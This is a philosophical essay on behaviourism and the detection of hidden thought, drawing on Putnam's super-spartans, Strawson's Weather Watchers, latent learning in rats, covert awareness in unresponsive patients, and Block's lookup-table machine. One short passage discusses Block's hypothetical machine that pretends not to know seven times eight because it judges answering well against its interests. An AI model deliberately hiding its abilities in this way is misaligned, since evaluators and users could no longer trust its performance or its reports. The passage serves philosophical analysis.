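A glass may be brittle and never break. To call it brittle is to say that it would break easily if something struck it. Ryle insisted that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". For him, brittleness is just this fact about the glass, not a cause of its breaking. Similarly, to say that a reader understands a story is to say that, even while she sits still, it is true that she would retell it correctly, laugh at a parody of it and complain about a film that changed the ending.

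The account can even cover a thought that occurs at a particular moment. Suppose that at ten past four the reader realises who the murderer is. A minute earlier she would have answered "no idea", and now she would answer "the doctor", so we can date the thought by the change in what she would say.

It is less clear that Ryle can explain the change. We normally suppose that the reader would say "the doctor" because she has worked it out, just as a chemist supposes that the glass breaks easily because of how its atoms are bonded. If a disposition is only a fact about what would happen, it doesn't cause what happens. This is a good objection to Ryle's view of what thought is, but it doesn't show that behavioural tests miss thought, because a single question would reveal what the reader had realised.

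### People who never show pain

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued directly against dispositional accounts of mind in a talk in December 1961. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) describes his target as logical behaviourism, the doctrine that mental events are "logical constructions out of actual and possible behavior events", much as some logicians had constructed numbers out of sets. If this were right, one could in principle translate any statement about pain into statements about what people do or would do. By then few philosophers still believed in a full translation, but many held that the meaning of "pain" guarantees at least some link with behaviour, for example that people in pain normally wince or complain.

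Putnam compares pain to a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio. Putnam thinks this didn't change the meaning of "polio", because the word had always referred to whatever normally caused those symptoms. Similarly, he thinks "pain" refers to whatever normally causes wincing and groaning, so pain can't be constructed out of the behaviour it causes.

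If pain is a cause, we should be able to imagine it without its usual effects. Putnam's super-spartans are people who have trained themselves, for reasons they consider important, to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They do not scream, flinch, sweat or grit their teeth, and they mention their agony in pleasant, even voices. They dislike pain as much as anybody, and hiding it takes great effort of will.

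A behaviourist can point out that much of the usual pattern survives. *Some objections to behaviorism*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, lists three remaining links: super-spartans still say when they are in pain, their untrained children still cry, and their pains still have the normal causes. Putnam's stories remove these one by one. After millions of years, super-spartan children are born speaking the language and already believing in the code. Another species feels pain only in a magnetic field that does its members no detectable damage. The super-super-spartans, who live in the "X-world", won't even admit to having pains. One of them may think that his pain is intolerable and that in another minute he will scream, and then that he mustn't because it would disgrace his family, while he pretends not to know what the word "pain" means.

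Putnam concludes that if this story contains no hidden contradiction, no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that somebody is in pain, not even one hedged with "normally" or "probably". Pain leads to behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and attitudes. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had made the same point about desire, in an argument that Block retells. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one you hold out only if she realises what it is, does not suspect you of offering her axle grease as a joke, and does not mind owing you a favour. Because the behaviour a desire leads to depends on the person's other mental states, the right combination of those states can hide the desire completely.

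Putnam imagines that we convert one adult super-spartan to our way of life, after which he groans like anyone else and reports that his earlier pains were no milder. A behaviourist might use this to argue that all super-spartans have a disposition to show pain, which only persuasion would trigger. The prisoner might likewise talk if his captors found the right argument. Putnam thinks it absurd that the pains of a whole people should depend on this one convert, but they would have the disposition as long as persuasion would work, even if nobody ever converted them. A better reply is to imagine super-spartans whom nobody could persuade. They would lack this disposition, but there is no reason to think they would feel less pain.

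The super-spartans show that a mental state can stay hidden, but not that a whole intelligence can. Apart from their silence about pain, they talk and act normally, and keeping up the pretence must take some intelligence. Most of them would do quite well in Turing's test, although an interrogator might find it odd that a witness seemed never to have heard of pain.

### Outward criteria

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria". We teach a child the word "pain" when she grazes her knee and cries. Without occasions like this, the word would have no agreed use, and a story in which people feel pain but never show it may not describe anything.

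Putnam agrees that nobody can teach the word "pain" by pointing to a sample of the feeling. But he distinguishes the conditions for talking about pain as we do from the conditions for pain to exist. People who learned the word in the ordinary way can use it to describe a world in which nobody winces. Wittgenstein's remark is in any case most plausible as a demand on kinds of inner process, not on every instance. The reader, the patient and the prisoner meet that demand because humans often say what they think.

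A blunter objection is that the X-world story is untestable, because its inhabitants behave exactly like people who know nothing of pain. Putnam replies that overt behaviour can't distinguish the two groups, but examining their brains might. Finding the electrical pattern that accompanies pain in us would not be enough, since a behaviourist could say that the X-worlders might be different. Putnam therefore imagines that scientists discover a new kind of brain wave in humans and a fairly simple scheme for decoding it into unspoken thoughts. If the same scheme turned the X-worlders' waves into coherent English, full of complaints about pain, chance could not explain the result, and no likely explanation suggests itself except that they were having those thoughts.

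Putnam compares this with finding cadmium in the sun. Scientists recognise the metal by its lines in the spectrum of sunlight, although nobody has heated any cadmium on the sun to check that the usual rule holds there. The conclusion is justified because it fits a large body of well-tested theory. Evidence of this kind could still be misleading. Putnam also imagines another kind of wave, found only in X-worlders, which decodes as gloating over how thoroughly they have fooled the Earthlings. In that case, he says, we would have to doubt the first decoding.

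This seems to me an adequate answer to the charge of untestability, but it doesn't fully answer Wittgenstein. Scientists would have to check the decoder by comparing its readings with what people say they were thinking. We could then use white-box evidence (evidence from a system's internal states) to detect a thought that a thinker never expressed, but we would trust that evidence only because other people had expressed their thoughts.

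### Block's unwilling machine

Block applies the argument about pain to intelligence. He begins with a revised version of Turing's test, which defines intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This improves on the operationalist definition, because a machine that fails a particular test for some unrelated reason may still have the disposition.

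But an intelligent machine might lack the disposition too. Block's example is a machine whose program makes it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. Asked for seven times eight, it might say it has no idea. Paralysed people and brains kept alive in vats also lack the usual dispositions. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* therefore concludes that no behavioural disposition is necessary for intelligence.

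These cases leave open whether a disposition to behave intelligently could be sufficient for intelligence. A person can fake pain, but anything that could fake intelligence under any questioning would apparently have to be intelligent. Block argues against this idea with a different example, the lookup-table machine.

Before doing so he offers the behaviourist a way out, which is to replace "disposition" with "capacity". To a first approximation, a disposition is a long list of statements of the form

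If input i, then output o.

A capacity is a list of statements that also mention the system's internal state:

If state s and input i, then output o.

For the unwilling machine, the first list contains the entry "if somebody asks for seven times eight, it says that it has no idea". The second contains "if it believes that good answers serve its interests, and somebody asks for seven times eight, it says fifty-six". For the patient, the state s includes having no curare in her blood. Both have the capacity to answer, but the machine does not want to use it and the patient cannot.

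Turing's three-position wheel shows the same difference without any psychology. If you remove the bulb from the lamp, the lamp stays dark whatever you do with the lever, so the machine has the same input-output mapping as an empty box with a dead lamp on top. But unlike the empty box, the machine still has a wheel turning inside, and its lamp would come on if the bulb were in place and you left the lever free for two seconds.

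Unlike Block, Milligan (2007) holds in *Whimsical Desires* that paralysed people keep their dispositions to act, and that this is part of what makes paralysis so frustrating. But he counts a disposition to try as a disposition to act, while Block counts only outward behaviour, so they need not disagree about the patient herself. Pelczar counts the brain's outputs rather than the body's. On that view, the patient's input-output mapping can be normal, because curare acts only where nerves meet muscle. The view does not help with the prisoner, whose brain sends no instruction to his tongue.

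### How much may change inside

Block expects some readers to object that a behaviourist who mentions internal states has conceded too much. He replies that the behaviourist can describe those states in physiological or functional terms rather than mental ones. A machine's capacity might depend, for example, on whether its fuses are intact. The descriptions may also be vague enough to remain somewhat behaviourist in spirit. If the concession is still too large, Block says, that only helps his argument, because he means to refute even this generous version of behaviourism.

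That is a fair way for him to argue, but it does not settle whether the capacity account is still behaviourist. It is behaviourist in that internal states serve only as conditions for getting the output, and intelligence still consists in the sensible replies that would follow. But it differs greatly from Ryle's view, because asking questions is no longer enough to establish whether a system is intelligent. A test samples a system's dispositions. To discover a capacity that the system isn't using, an examiner must either change its internal state, by waiting for a drug to wear off or winning a prisoner's trust, or look inside the system.

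Mental terms are also easier to avoid for the patient than for the prisoner. A chemist can describe blood without curare in purely chemical terms. But to say which brain states would make the prisoner talk, a physiologist would have to find those in which he wants to help and believes that talking is safe. The final description might mention only neurons, but nobody could compile it without knowing which neurons went with which beliefs.

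We must also decide which internal changes to allow when judging what someone has the capacity to do. In a note, Block rejects the idea that someone has the capacity to do anything he possibly could do. By that standard, Jimmy Carter had the capacity to bear children, since surgeons in some possible world have given him a womb. Block distinguishes the capacities someone has from those he might have had. Someone who knows no Chinese might converse in it after ten years of study, but he doesn't have that capacity today.

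The permitted changes must therefore release an ability without creating it. An antidote to curare clearly releases an ability, while ten years of Chinese lessons clearly create one. In a harder case, we would have to know which abilities the system already has to decide whether a change released one or created one, but the capacity account was supposed to tell us what it is to have an ability.

### The Weather Watchers

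Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the Weather Watchers, creatures that think but cannot act. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (Atheist Ethicist, 2018) quotes the passage. Weather Watchers live rooted to the ground across the surface of a planet and take a profound interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they conceive of an objective world in space. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", and they are not even disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, with good enough translators, any two intelligent agents who speak different languages might manage some kind of conversation. Translators could not help a Weather Watcher converse, because it produces nothing to translate.

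The patient under curare has a complete apparatus for speaking, which the drug has interrupted, so an engineer could connect a loudspeaker to the nerves that would have moved the tongue. A Weather Watcher has no such nerves, and nothing that happens in it amounts to trying to speak. To give it a voice, the engineer would have to build a device that turned its thoughts into attempts to say something and those attempts into words.

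According to Milligan, Strawson holds that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan illustrates the rule with his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if somebody first organised it into a copy of him, but nobody would say that the pile is disposed to applaud. The rule concerns dispositions, but the reason for it applies equally to capacities. The engineer's device turns the Weather Watcher into an agent, so the Weather Watcher did not have the capacity to answer before she installed it. If the Weather Watcher was already thinking, the capacity account is false.

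A behaviourist may object that the comparison with the pile is unfair, because organising the chemicals would create the mind that enjoys the opera, whereas the loudspeaker would only give a voice to thoughts that were already there. This distinction is reasonable, but to draw it, a behaviourist must assume that the Weather Watcher has thoughts whether or not anybody installs the loudspeaker, and use those thoughts to decide which capacities it has. That would be circular, because the capacity account was meant to explain thought by capacities.

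The behaviourist's remaining option is to deny that Weather Watchers think, and Strawson has no proof that they do. His *Mental Reality* defines a mental being as one that has experiences, or is equipped to have them, whatever its behaviour. He imagines a machine that sorts discs from squares, and says that neither it nor any cleverer machine is a mental being if it lacks experience. He says that in treating experience as crucial he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". The definition also does not equate intelligence with experience, since a creature might feel the warmth of the sun without thinking anything about it. Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers are intelligent, and his opponents can ask whether the stipulation makes sense.

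### Beliefs, desires and plans that lead nowhere

Functionalists hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, which usually includes what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what it leads the creature to do. A state that could never contribute to an action lacks part of this usual role, which gives functionalists a reason to doubt that it counts as thought.

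The doubt is most serious for desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory explains desire by dispositions to act. In the version Michael Smith has defended, to want a mango is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to get you one. You may never act on that disposition, because you are asleep or want something else more, but you must have it. This theory implies that a creature with no dispositions to act has no desires. Smith discussed the example in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998), and Strawson responded in *Replies to Noam Chomsky, Pierre Jacob, Michael Smith, and Paul Snowdon* (1998).

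In a 2017 chapter that Atheist Ethicist summarises, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker accept the consequence that Weather Watchers have no desires. They argue that a person can desire something only if at least one kind of action is open to her that she does not regard as useless for bringing it about. They infer that nobody can desire what she believes is already so, since there would be nothing left to do.

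Döring and Eker's account has odd results, as the blog shows with an example borrowed from the philosopher Graham Forbes. A woman who wants God to exist is unsure at first, comes to believe that God exists, and later loses her faith. On their account, her desire disappears while she believes and reappears when she stops. It is more natural to say that she wanted the same thing throughout, just as a magnetic field remains when the compass detecting it is broken.

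Milligan raises the related objection that people want many things they know they cannot affect. The bereaved want the dead back, but grief disposes people to act in other ways, so it is not a clear example of desire without any disposition to act. Milligan prefers the case of a man who hopes that his friend's theory about a strange substance on a distant planet is correct. The man has no interest in the planet and cannot alter what the substance is, but he wants the theory to be true for his friend's sake. He need not even feel frustrated. Defenders of the action theory can answer that this is only a wish or, as the encyclopedia reports, that the disposition exists but moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on it.

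Calling the man's hope a wish looks like a way of protecting the theory, since the hope may matter to him more than many things he could easily get. But Milligan's example does not show that the Weather Watchers, who never act, could have desires. The man acts on many other desires, and one could argue that he can have an idle one only because of them.

The encyclopedia attributes to Strawson a pleasure-based theory of desire, which he would apply to the Weather Watchers: a creature wants sunshine if it is disposed to be pleased when the day seems sunny and displeased when it does not. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that the Weather Watchers undermine the idea of wanting as a disposition to act, but questions how far Strawson argues for his positive claim about the link between wanting and feeling. One can use the example to criticise the action theory without accepting Strawson's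 replacement.

But Premise 2 is about thought, and a creature might think without wanting anything. Suppose that a Weather Watcher sees dark clouds in the west and expects rain. When the afternoon stays dry, the Weather Watcher is surprised and concludes that the wind must have changed. It based its expectation on what it saw and on other beliefs, and gave it up when the evidence went against it. The expectation therefore plays a large part of the causal role that functionalists assign to belief, and lacks only the link to action. Block mentions a plausible view on which intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. This view does not require any output, so a functionalist who holds it could accept that Weather Watchers are intelligent, provided that they have enough of the required states.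 Hawkins could accept this too, because he treats prediction as the proof of intelligence, and Weather Watchers would be best at predicting the weather.

Planning, however, means being set on doing something. A creature that can't do anything, and knows it, can at most work out what somebody would have to do. Legg and Hutter's silent planner may know the winning strategy for every game, but it is odd to say it plans to win if it has no tendency to play. The functionalist objection therefore rules out plans and perhaps desires, but it doesn't rule out forecasting, inference and surprise, which are enough for premise 2.

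A separate question is whether anyone could have a reason to believe that a Weather Watcher has thoughts. Atheist Ethicist compares desires that never show with a force that is always cancelled by an equal and opposite force. Such a force might exist, but nothing we observe gives us a reason to postulate it. Putnam's decoder could give us a reason to believe in these thoughts if the Weather Watchers had brains like ours. Otherwise, scientists would need a new decoder, which they could never check against anything a Weather Watcher said. By contrast, a doctor who wonders whether a patient was thinking under curare can ask her once the drug wears off.

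## People who cannot respond and animals that learn without showing it

The super-spartans and the Weather Watchers are invented, so an opponent can reply that the stories make no sense. That objection does not apply to real rats and patients. Psychologists have measured learning in rats that had shown very little sign of it, and neurologists have found patients whose brain activity shows that they are following instructions, although they give no response at the bedside. Both findings support premise 2, that thought can occur without affecting outputs, but each supports a different reading of it.

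### Rats with no reason to hurry

According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, the leading theories for much of the first half of the twentieth century held that learning strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response. Proponents often compared this to a telephone switchboard, which couples incoming signals to outgoing ones. Under Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection, making the response it follows more likely. If that is all learning is, a rat that has run a maze ten times without a reward and is hardly any quicker has hardly learned anything.

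Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested this in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). They put three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day and timed them. The first group found food in the goal box every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

The rats that always found food got steadily faster, while those that never did improved only a little. Until day 11, the late-fed rats did no better than the unfed ones. By day 12, after a single meal in the maze, they did as well as the rats fed there every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. The textbook account at Nova Southeastern University (2008) adds that they went on to do better than those rats.

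The rats that always found food had needed many runs to become that fast, so one meal could hardly have taught the late-fed rats the maze. They must have learned most of it during the ten days when they had no reason to hurry. Psychologists call this latent learning and now teach the experiment as the source of the distinction between what an animal has learned and how it performs, as in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. Judging the late-fed rats by their times on day 10 would have given a false negative.

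Even the unfed rats improved slightly, which *Tell me why*, a paper on memory, attributes to the small reward of getting out of the maze. A defender of the law of effect could argue that the late-fed rats had been learning from that reward all along. But if a small reward teaches a rat as much as a large one, the large one must mainly affect how fast the rat chooses to run, so this defence relies on the distinction between learning and performance.

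It is less clear what the rats had learned. Tolman and Honzik concluded that they had learned the layout of the maze, and Tolman came to believe that rats carry something like a map in their heads. A memory for the right sequence of turns would explain the times equally well. Tolman's best-known evidence for a map came from a different experiment, the sunburst maze, which tested whether rats would take a shortcut they had never used. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the attempts to repeat that experiment and found poor replicability and little evidence of shortcuts. Latent learning itself has been found in mazes of several designs, including some with doors that stopped the rats from turning back. However, *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that how much it helps depends on what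 the animals do while exploring.

The experiment refutes the view that learning is the same as performance, but it is consistent with the idea that learning is a change in an input-output mapping. Suppose that two rats run equally slowly today, one after ten days in the maze and the other on its first visit, and that both find food at the end. Tomorrow, the experienced rat will run much faster than the newcomer. The two rats are like Turing's wheel in positions 1 and 2, where the lamp is off in both but would come on at different times. Tolman and Honzik discovered the hidden learning from behaviour alone, by changing an input, the food, and watching what the rats did next.

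### The locked-in state

In the locked-in state, a person is awake and understands speech but has lost almost all voluntary movement, usually because of damage to the brainstem. Most locked-in patients can still blink or move their eyes up and down, so they can answer yes or no, and can spell out words if somebody recites the alphabet. An examiner who asks only for speech or a squeeze of the hand will miss that they are aware. Asking for a blink corrects the mistake, so the problem here was that the examiner tested the wrong behaviour.

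In the complete locked-in state, the eyes stop responding too. According to *What names for covert awareness?*, diseases that gradually paralyse people, such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, can lead to this state. Doctors usually know that these patients could think before the paralysis became complete, and have little reason to suppose that it has destroyed their minds.

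Doctors cannot be sure of this with someone who has survived a severe head injury or a cardiac arrest, because the same event may have damaged both movement and thought. They distinguish several conditions by behaviour. A patient in a coma does not wake. One in a vegetative state, which many neurologists now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, opens her eyes but shows no sign of awareness. A minimally conscious patient shows signs of awareness that come and go, such as following a moving object with her eyes.

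Some of these diagnoses are wrong because the examination was poor. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, put misdiagnosis at nearly 40 per cent of cases when examiners lack sensitive assessment tools. Better bedside examinations would correct many of those mistakes, but some patients show no response to commands even in the best examination.

### Tennis in a brain scanner

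In *Detecting awareness in the vegetative state* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a young woman diagnosed as vegetative. They put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and asked her to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers given the same instruction.

To pass, a patient must understand the instruction, remember it and keep following it for minutes at a time. Researchers require this sustained activity to try to rule out an automatic reaction to the word "tennis", like the way a familiar name can catch a sleeper's attention. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* likewise distinguishes patients who follow a command from patients whose brains process speech but who show no evidence of doing so consciously.

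Martin Monti and colleagues gave better evidence against the sceptic in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010). They tested 54 patients with similar instructions, and five succeeded. Schnakers and colleagues class two of the five as vegetative and three as minimally conscious. One patient then answered questions about his own life by imagining a movement for one answer and a place for the other. An automatic response to words could not explain this, because the right imagery depended on a fact about his life that was not in the question.

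Few patients are likely to manage this, because they have to hold two kinds of imagery in mind, remember which one means yes, work out the answer and then produce the right imagery. Many people with serious brain injuries who understand what they hear would fail at one of these steps.

### A quarter of the silent patients

The largest of these studies, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled data on 353 adults, collected at six centres between 2006 and 2023. The title refers to the condition of patients who follow commands in a brain test but not at the bedside. Trained staff examined each patient with a standard bedside scale, without knowing the results of the brain tests. Within a week of that examination, the patient also had functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes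 on the scalp) or both. The instructions in these tests included imagining a game of tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand.

A test of brain activity showed that 60 of the 241 patients who made no visible response to commands (25 per cent) were following them. Only 43 of the other 112 patients, who did respond visibly, passed the same test.

| Bedside diagnosis | Responds visibly to commands? | Patients | Passed a brain test |
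|---|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | no | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, no response to commands | no | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, follows commands or speaks intelligibly | yes | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | yes | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The last two rows matter as much as the first two because they show that a brain measurement can give false negatives, just as a conversation can. Of the 112 visibly responsive patients, 69 (62 per cent) failed a test of something they had been seen to do. About half of the patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state failed, although they could use everyday objects properly or answer simple questions about where they were.

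Bodien and colleagues suggest several causes. Imagining a movement for minutes may demand more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. These patients' alertness fluctuates, so someone who followed commands on Monday may be unable to on Tuesday. The researchers also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid crediting anyone with a response by chance, and stricter thresholds miss more real responses.

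EEG and functional MRI hardly agreed with each other either. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Among the silent patients, 46 per cent of those who had both tests passed at least one, compared with 18 per cent of those who had only MRI and 13 per cent of those who had only EEG. The higher pass rate with both tests may mean that each method detects patients the other misses, or that a second test gives patients another opportunity to pass by chance.

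The 25 per cent figure is not an estimate for all such patients. The share ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different tasks and analyses. Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) reports that many patients took part because relatives had heard about the study and contacted the researchers. Those with older injuries had also all survived long enough to take part. Schnakers and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that put the figure for vegetative patients at 14 to 17 per cent.

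### Passing without any command

Any estimate of how many silent patients were following commands depends heavily on how often the brain test misses patients who are following them and how often it passes patients who aren't. Suppose that silent patients who follow commands pass 38 per cent of the time, the same rate as patients who follow them visibly, and that patients who aren't following commands never pass. Then 60 passes would imply that about 156 of the 241 silent patients, or 65 per cent, were following commands. If one in five of the patients who weren't following commands also passed, the share would drop to about 27 per cent. The calculation is crude, since silent patients who follow commands may find the test harder or easier than those who follow them visibly.

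A simple way to look for false positives is to analyse a recording made when nobody gave a command. Young, Nagel, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) called this a "ghost response check" in *Covert Consciousness*. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) did this in a preprint, *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on ordinary hospital recordings from 974 patients, pretending that commands had come at set times, so any response the analyses found had to be an error.

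Seven of the ten analyses detected a response in at most 7 per cent of patients. The other three detected responses in 14, 22 and 23 per cent, and performed about as badly on 730 new patients. Allowing several attempts made the results worse. With one of these three analyses, the share of patients who passed at least once rose from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven. The three analyses also detected responses in 12 to 27 per cent of patients in a coma a day after cardiac arrest.

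Gorenshtein and colleagues traced the worst result, from an analysis published in 2011, to a statistical mistake. The analysis treated several measurements taken during one command as independent, which made chance differences look more significant than they were. When they corrected this, the analysis found a response in fewer than 1 per cent of new patients who had received no command, and it still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated imagined movement with rest.

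Bodien and colleagues list this 2011 analysis among four EEG methods that their centres had tried on healthy people. The other three did much better in the ghost response check. Gorenshtein and colleagues warn that these results don't show that any particular patient in the 2024 study was a false positive. They had rebuilt the analyses from publications and public code, and when they had two of them rebuilt a second time from the same publications, the two versions often disagreed about the same recording. The results are still a reason to treat the 25 per cent figure as uncertain in both directions. We can be much more confident that covert command-following exists, because the evidence from the patient who answered questions does not depend on any of these EEG analyses.

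### Newer methods and current advice

Later work has tried cheaper bedside equipment. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the skull to measure oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* reports that, in a task that involved moving the tongue, the method detected a response in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. Patients with a detected response had about three times the odds of following commands within a week, but with so few patients the difference could easily be due to chance. The review *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes a larger study that found covert awareness in 7 of 50 patients, who were more likely to recover well.

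European guidelines suggest that doctors consider using functional MRI or EEG while giving the patient commands, as one part of the assessment. American guidelines allow such tests when bedside findings remain ambiguous. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe both as weak recommendations. The Royal College of Physicians wanted more research before doctors used the methods routinely. In 2024 the Harvard Gazette reported that no professional guideline explained how to carry out the tests and that most centres could not offer them. Schnakers and colleagues surveyed 96 specialists and found that 28 per cent used tests with active tasks.

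The test result can influence whether a family and its doctors continue life support. A false negative may lead them to treat a patient who can hear them as though she could not, and a false positive may give them unfounded hope that a patient is conscious.

### Is brain activity an output?

There are two ways to describe the scanner results. The first is that behavioural tests missed real thought, and researchers discovered it by looking inside the head. *Can she hear me?*, a paper on whether these patients suffer, uses this kind of description when it refers to a dissociation between awareness and visible movement. The second is that the scanner gave the patient a new output channel, and the test was still behavioural because it compared instructions with responses. Schnakers and colleagues found agreement among specialists on a definition that fits this second description, because it refers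 to patients who may be able to follow commands or communicate "by modulating their own neural activity".

The new-channel description is accurate about the procedure. The examiner gives an instruction, waits, and checks whether the patient's brain activity differs from its activity at rest. The patient who answered questions used imagined tennis as an arbitrary code for "yes", just as a locked-in patient might use one blink. The unwilling prisoner could defeat this test too, by declining to imagine anything.

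This does not show that the bedside examination was adequate. The patient needed no new ability to use the scanner. If she could understand a request and hold it in mind there, she could very probably have done so in bed the day before, when no question would have produced a visible answer. On the capacity account, she had that ability all along, because the scanner, like an antidote to curare, only let her show it.

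The disagreement is then about where the system ends. Pelczar put the boundary at the motor neurons, but real injuries can lie further in. *What names for covert awareness?* describes a covertly aware patient with damage to the connection between the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the primary motor cortex. If that damage kept his answers from reaching his motor neurons, his mapping as Pelczar defines it was abnormal even though he could follow an instruction. Pelczar could move the boundary inwards to include such patients. But if he moves it whenever somebody detects a thought further in, anything an instrument can pick up becomes an output, and no evidence counts as internal. Step 5, the claim that behavioural tests cannot capture intelligence, would then be false only because every test would count as behavioural.

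A more useful distinction depends on how the examiner uses the signal. She is treating it as an output if she relies only on whether it matches her instructions, and would accept a blink, a twitch or a brain wave equally well, but she is using white-box evidence if she relies on knowing what that kind of activity does in a brain.

Changing the code can help tell these apart. If a patient can imagine tennis to mean "yes" today and "no" tomorrow, the examiner can understand his answers just by recognising the two patterns, without a theory of what the motor areas do. A harder test is whether the method can reveal a thought that the patient is not trying to signal. Putnam's imaginary decoder could, since it read the complaints of people who were hiding their pain. A scanner that worked on the unwilling prisoner would give white-box evidence by any definition.

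Most of the evidence from patients falls short of that. Owen's patient comes closest, because her brain activity during imagery resembled that of healthy people, so the researchers could infer something about what she was imagining. Many EEG tests establish much less. When Gorenshtein and colleagues compared imagined movements of the left and right hands in 47 patients with recent strokes, the corrected 2011 analysis distinguished the two in only 4 per cent of patients. Such tests can show that a patient is doing something when asked, but seldom what. Researchers can also record brain activity while a patient listens to speech, which requires no cooperation, but the results don't settle whether she understands it consciously. The best evidence of hidden thought in these patients is still their ability to follow instructions.

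If "do" means moving, the cases are therefore good support for the second reading of premise 2, on which a thought may make no difference to what someone would do, however she was questioned. They don't support the third reading, which concerns thinkers who would stay silent even if able and willing to answer, because every patient who passed could respond once an examiner had a way to detect the response.

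### How researchers check the brain test

To measure how often a brain test misses people who are following commands, researchers need people known to be following them. They start with healthy volunteers, who can confirm afterwards that they did what they were asked. The centres in the study by Bodien and colleagues had tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 volunteers, and between 70 and 100 per cent of each group passed. The visibly responsive patients were a harder check because their brains were also injured, and most of them failed the test.

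A failed test is hard to interpret without some visible sign of cooperation. Gorenshtein and colleagues ran another analysis on the 47 stroke patients, who were awake and had been told to imagine moving their hands. It detected a response in only nine. Nobody had verified that the other 38 were imagining anything, so the researchers could not say how many of them had imagined the movement without the test detecting it.

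Recovery gives a partial check on the patients who show no response at all. Those who pass a brain test tend to recover sooner and more fully, which could be because the test detects a working mind or only because it detects a less damaged brain. A recovered patient who remembered the instructions would be better evidence, but a patient who doesn't remember them may still have followed them.

Researchers can check for false positives without needing anyone to respond, because they can use recordings made when no command was given. They could do this even with a Weather Watcher, but they could not find out how many of its thoughts their instruments miss.

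## Sensible answers without thought: the lookup-table machine

Patients who follow commands in a scanner but not at the bedside are thinking without giving visible answers. Premise 3 of the argument drawn from Hawkins is that systems with the same outputs can differ in whether they think. Supporting it requires an example of something that gives sensible answers without thinking, and philosophers have mostly used an imaginary machine that looks up its replies in an enormous table.

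### Filling the table

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a machine in 1956, in their preface to the collection *Automata Studies*. Its designer would choose a response in advance for every situation it could face, including everything that had happened to it so far, and the machine would only have to look up the response in a kind of dictionary. Shannon and McCarthy thought that, with a suitable dictionary, it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking, although we wouldn't ordinarily call what it did thinking. They suggested that a better definition would have to consider how a machine arrives at its answers, since we distinguish someone who works out a problem from someone who has memorised the solution.

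Block developed the idea in much more detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. His machine has to keep up a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers goes through every string of sentences that could be typed in that time and keeps those in which the second speaker always makes sense. The first speaker may type anything, and if she asks for nonsense, nonsense is a sensible reply. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply.

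The machine stores these strings on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine picks one of the strings that begin with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It always finds a suitable string because the programmers kept every sensible conversation, whatever the interrogator might say.

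Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each remark that could follow, and so on down a branching tree. If an interrogator spoke three times and had only three remarks to choose from each time, the programmers would need to write 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 replies. *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995) gives sample entries, with the aunt renamed Bubbles. If the interrogator asks her to explain general relativity, she tells him to ask her nephew, who is the professor. If he then types a row of x's and y's, she answers that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

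This machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types within the hour, so it has the capacity that counts as intelligence under the most cautious version of behaviourism Block considers. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that no behavioural disposition or capacity is sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

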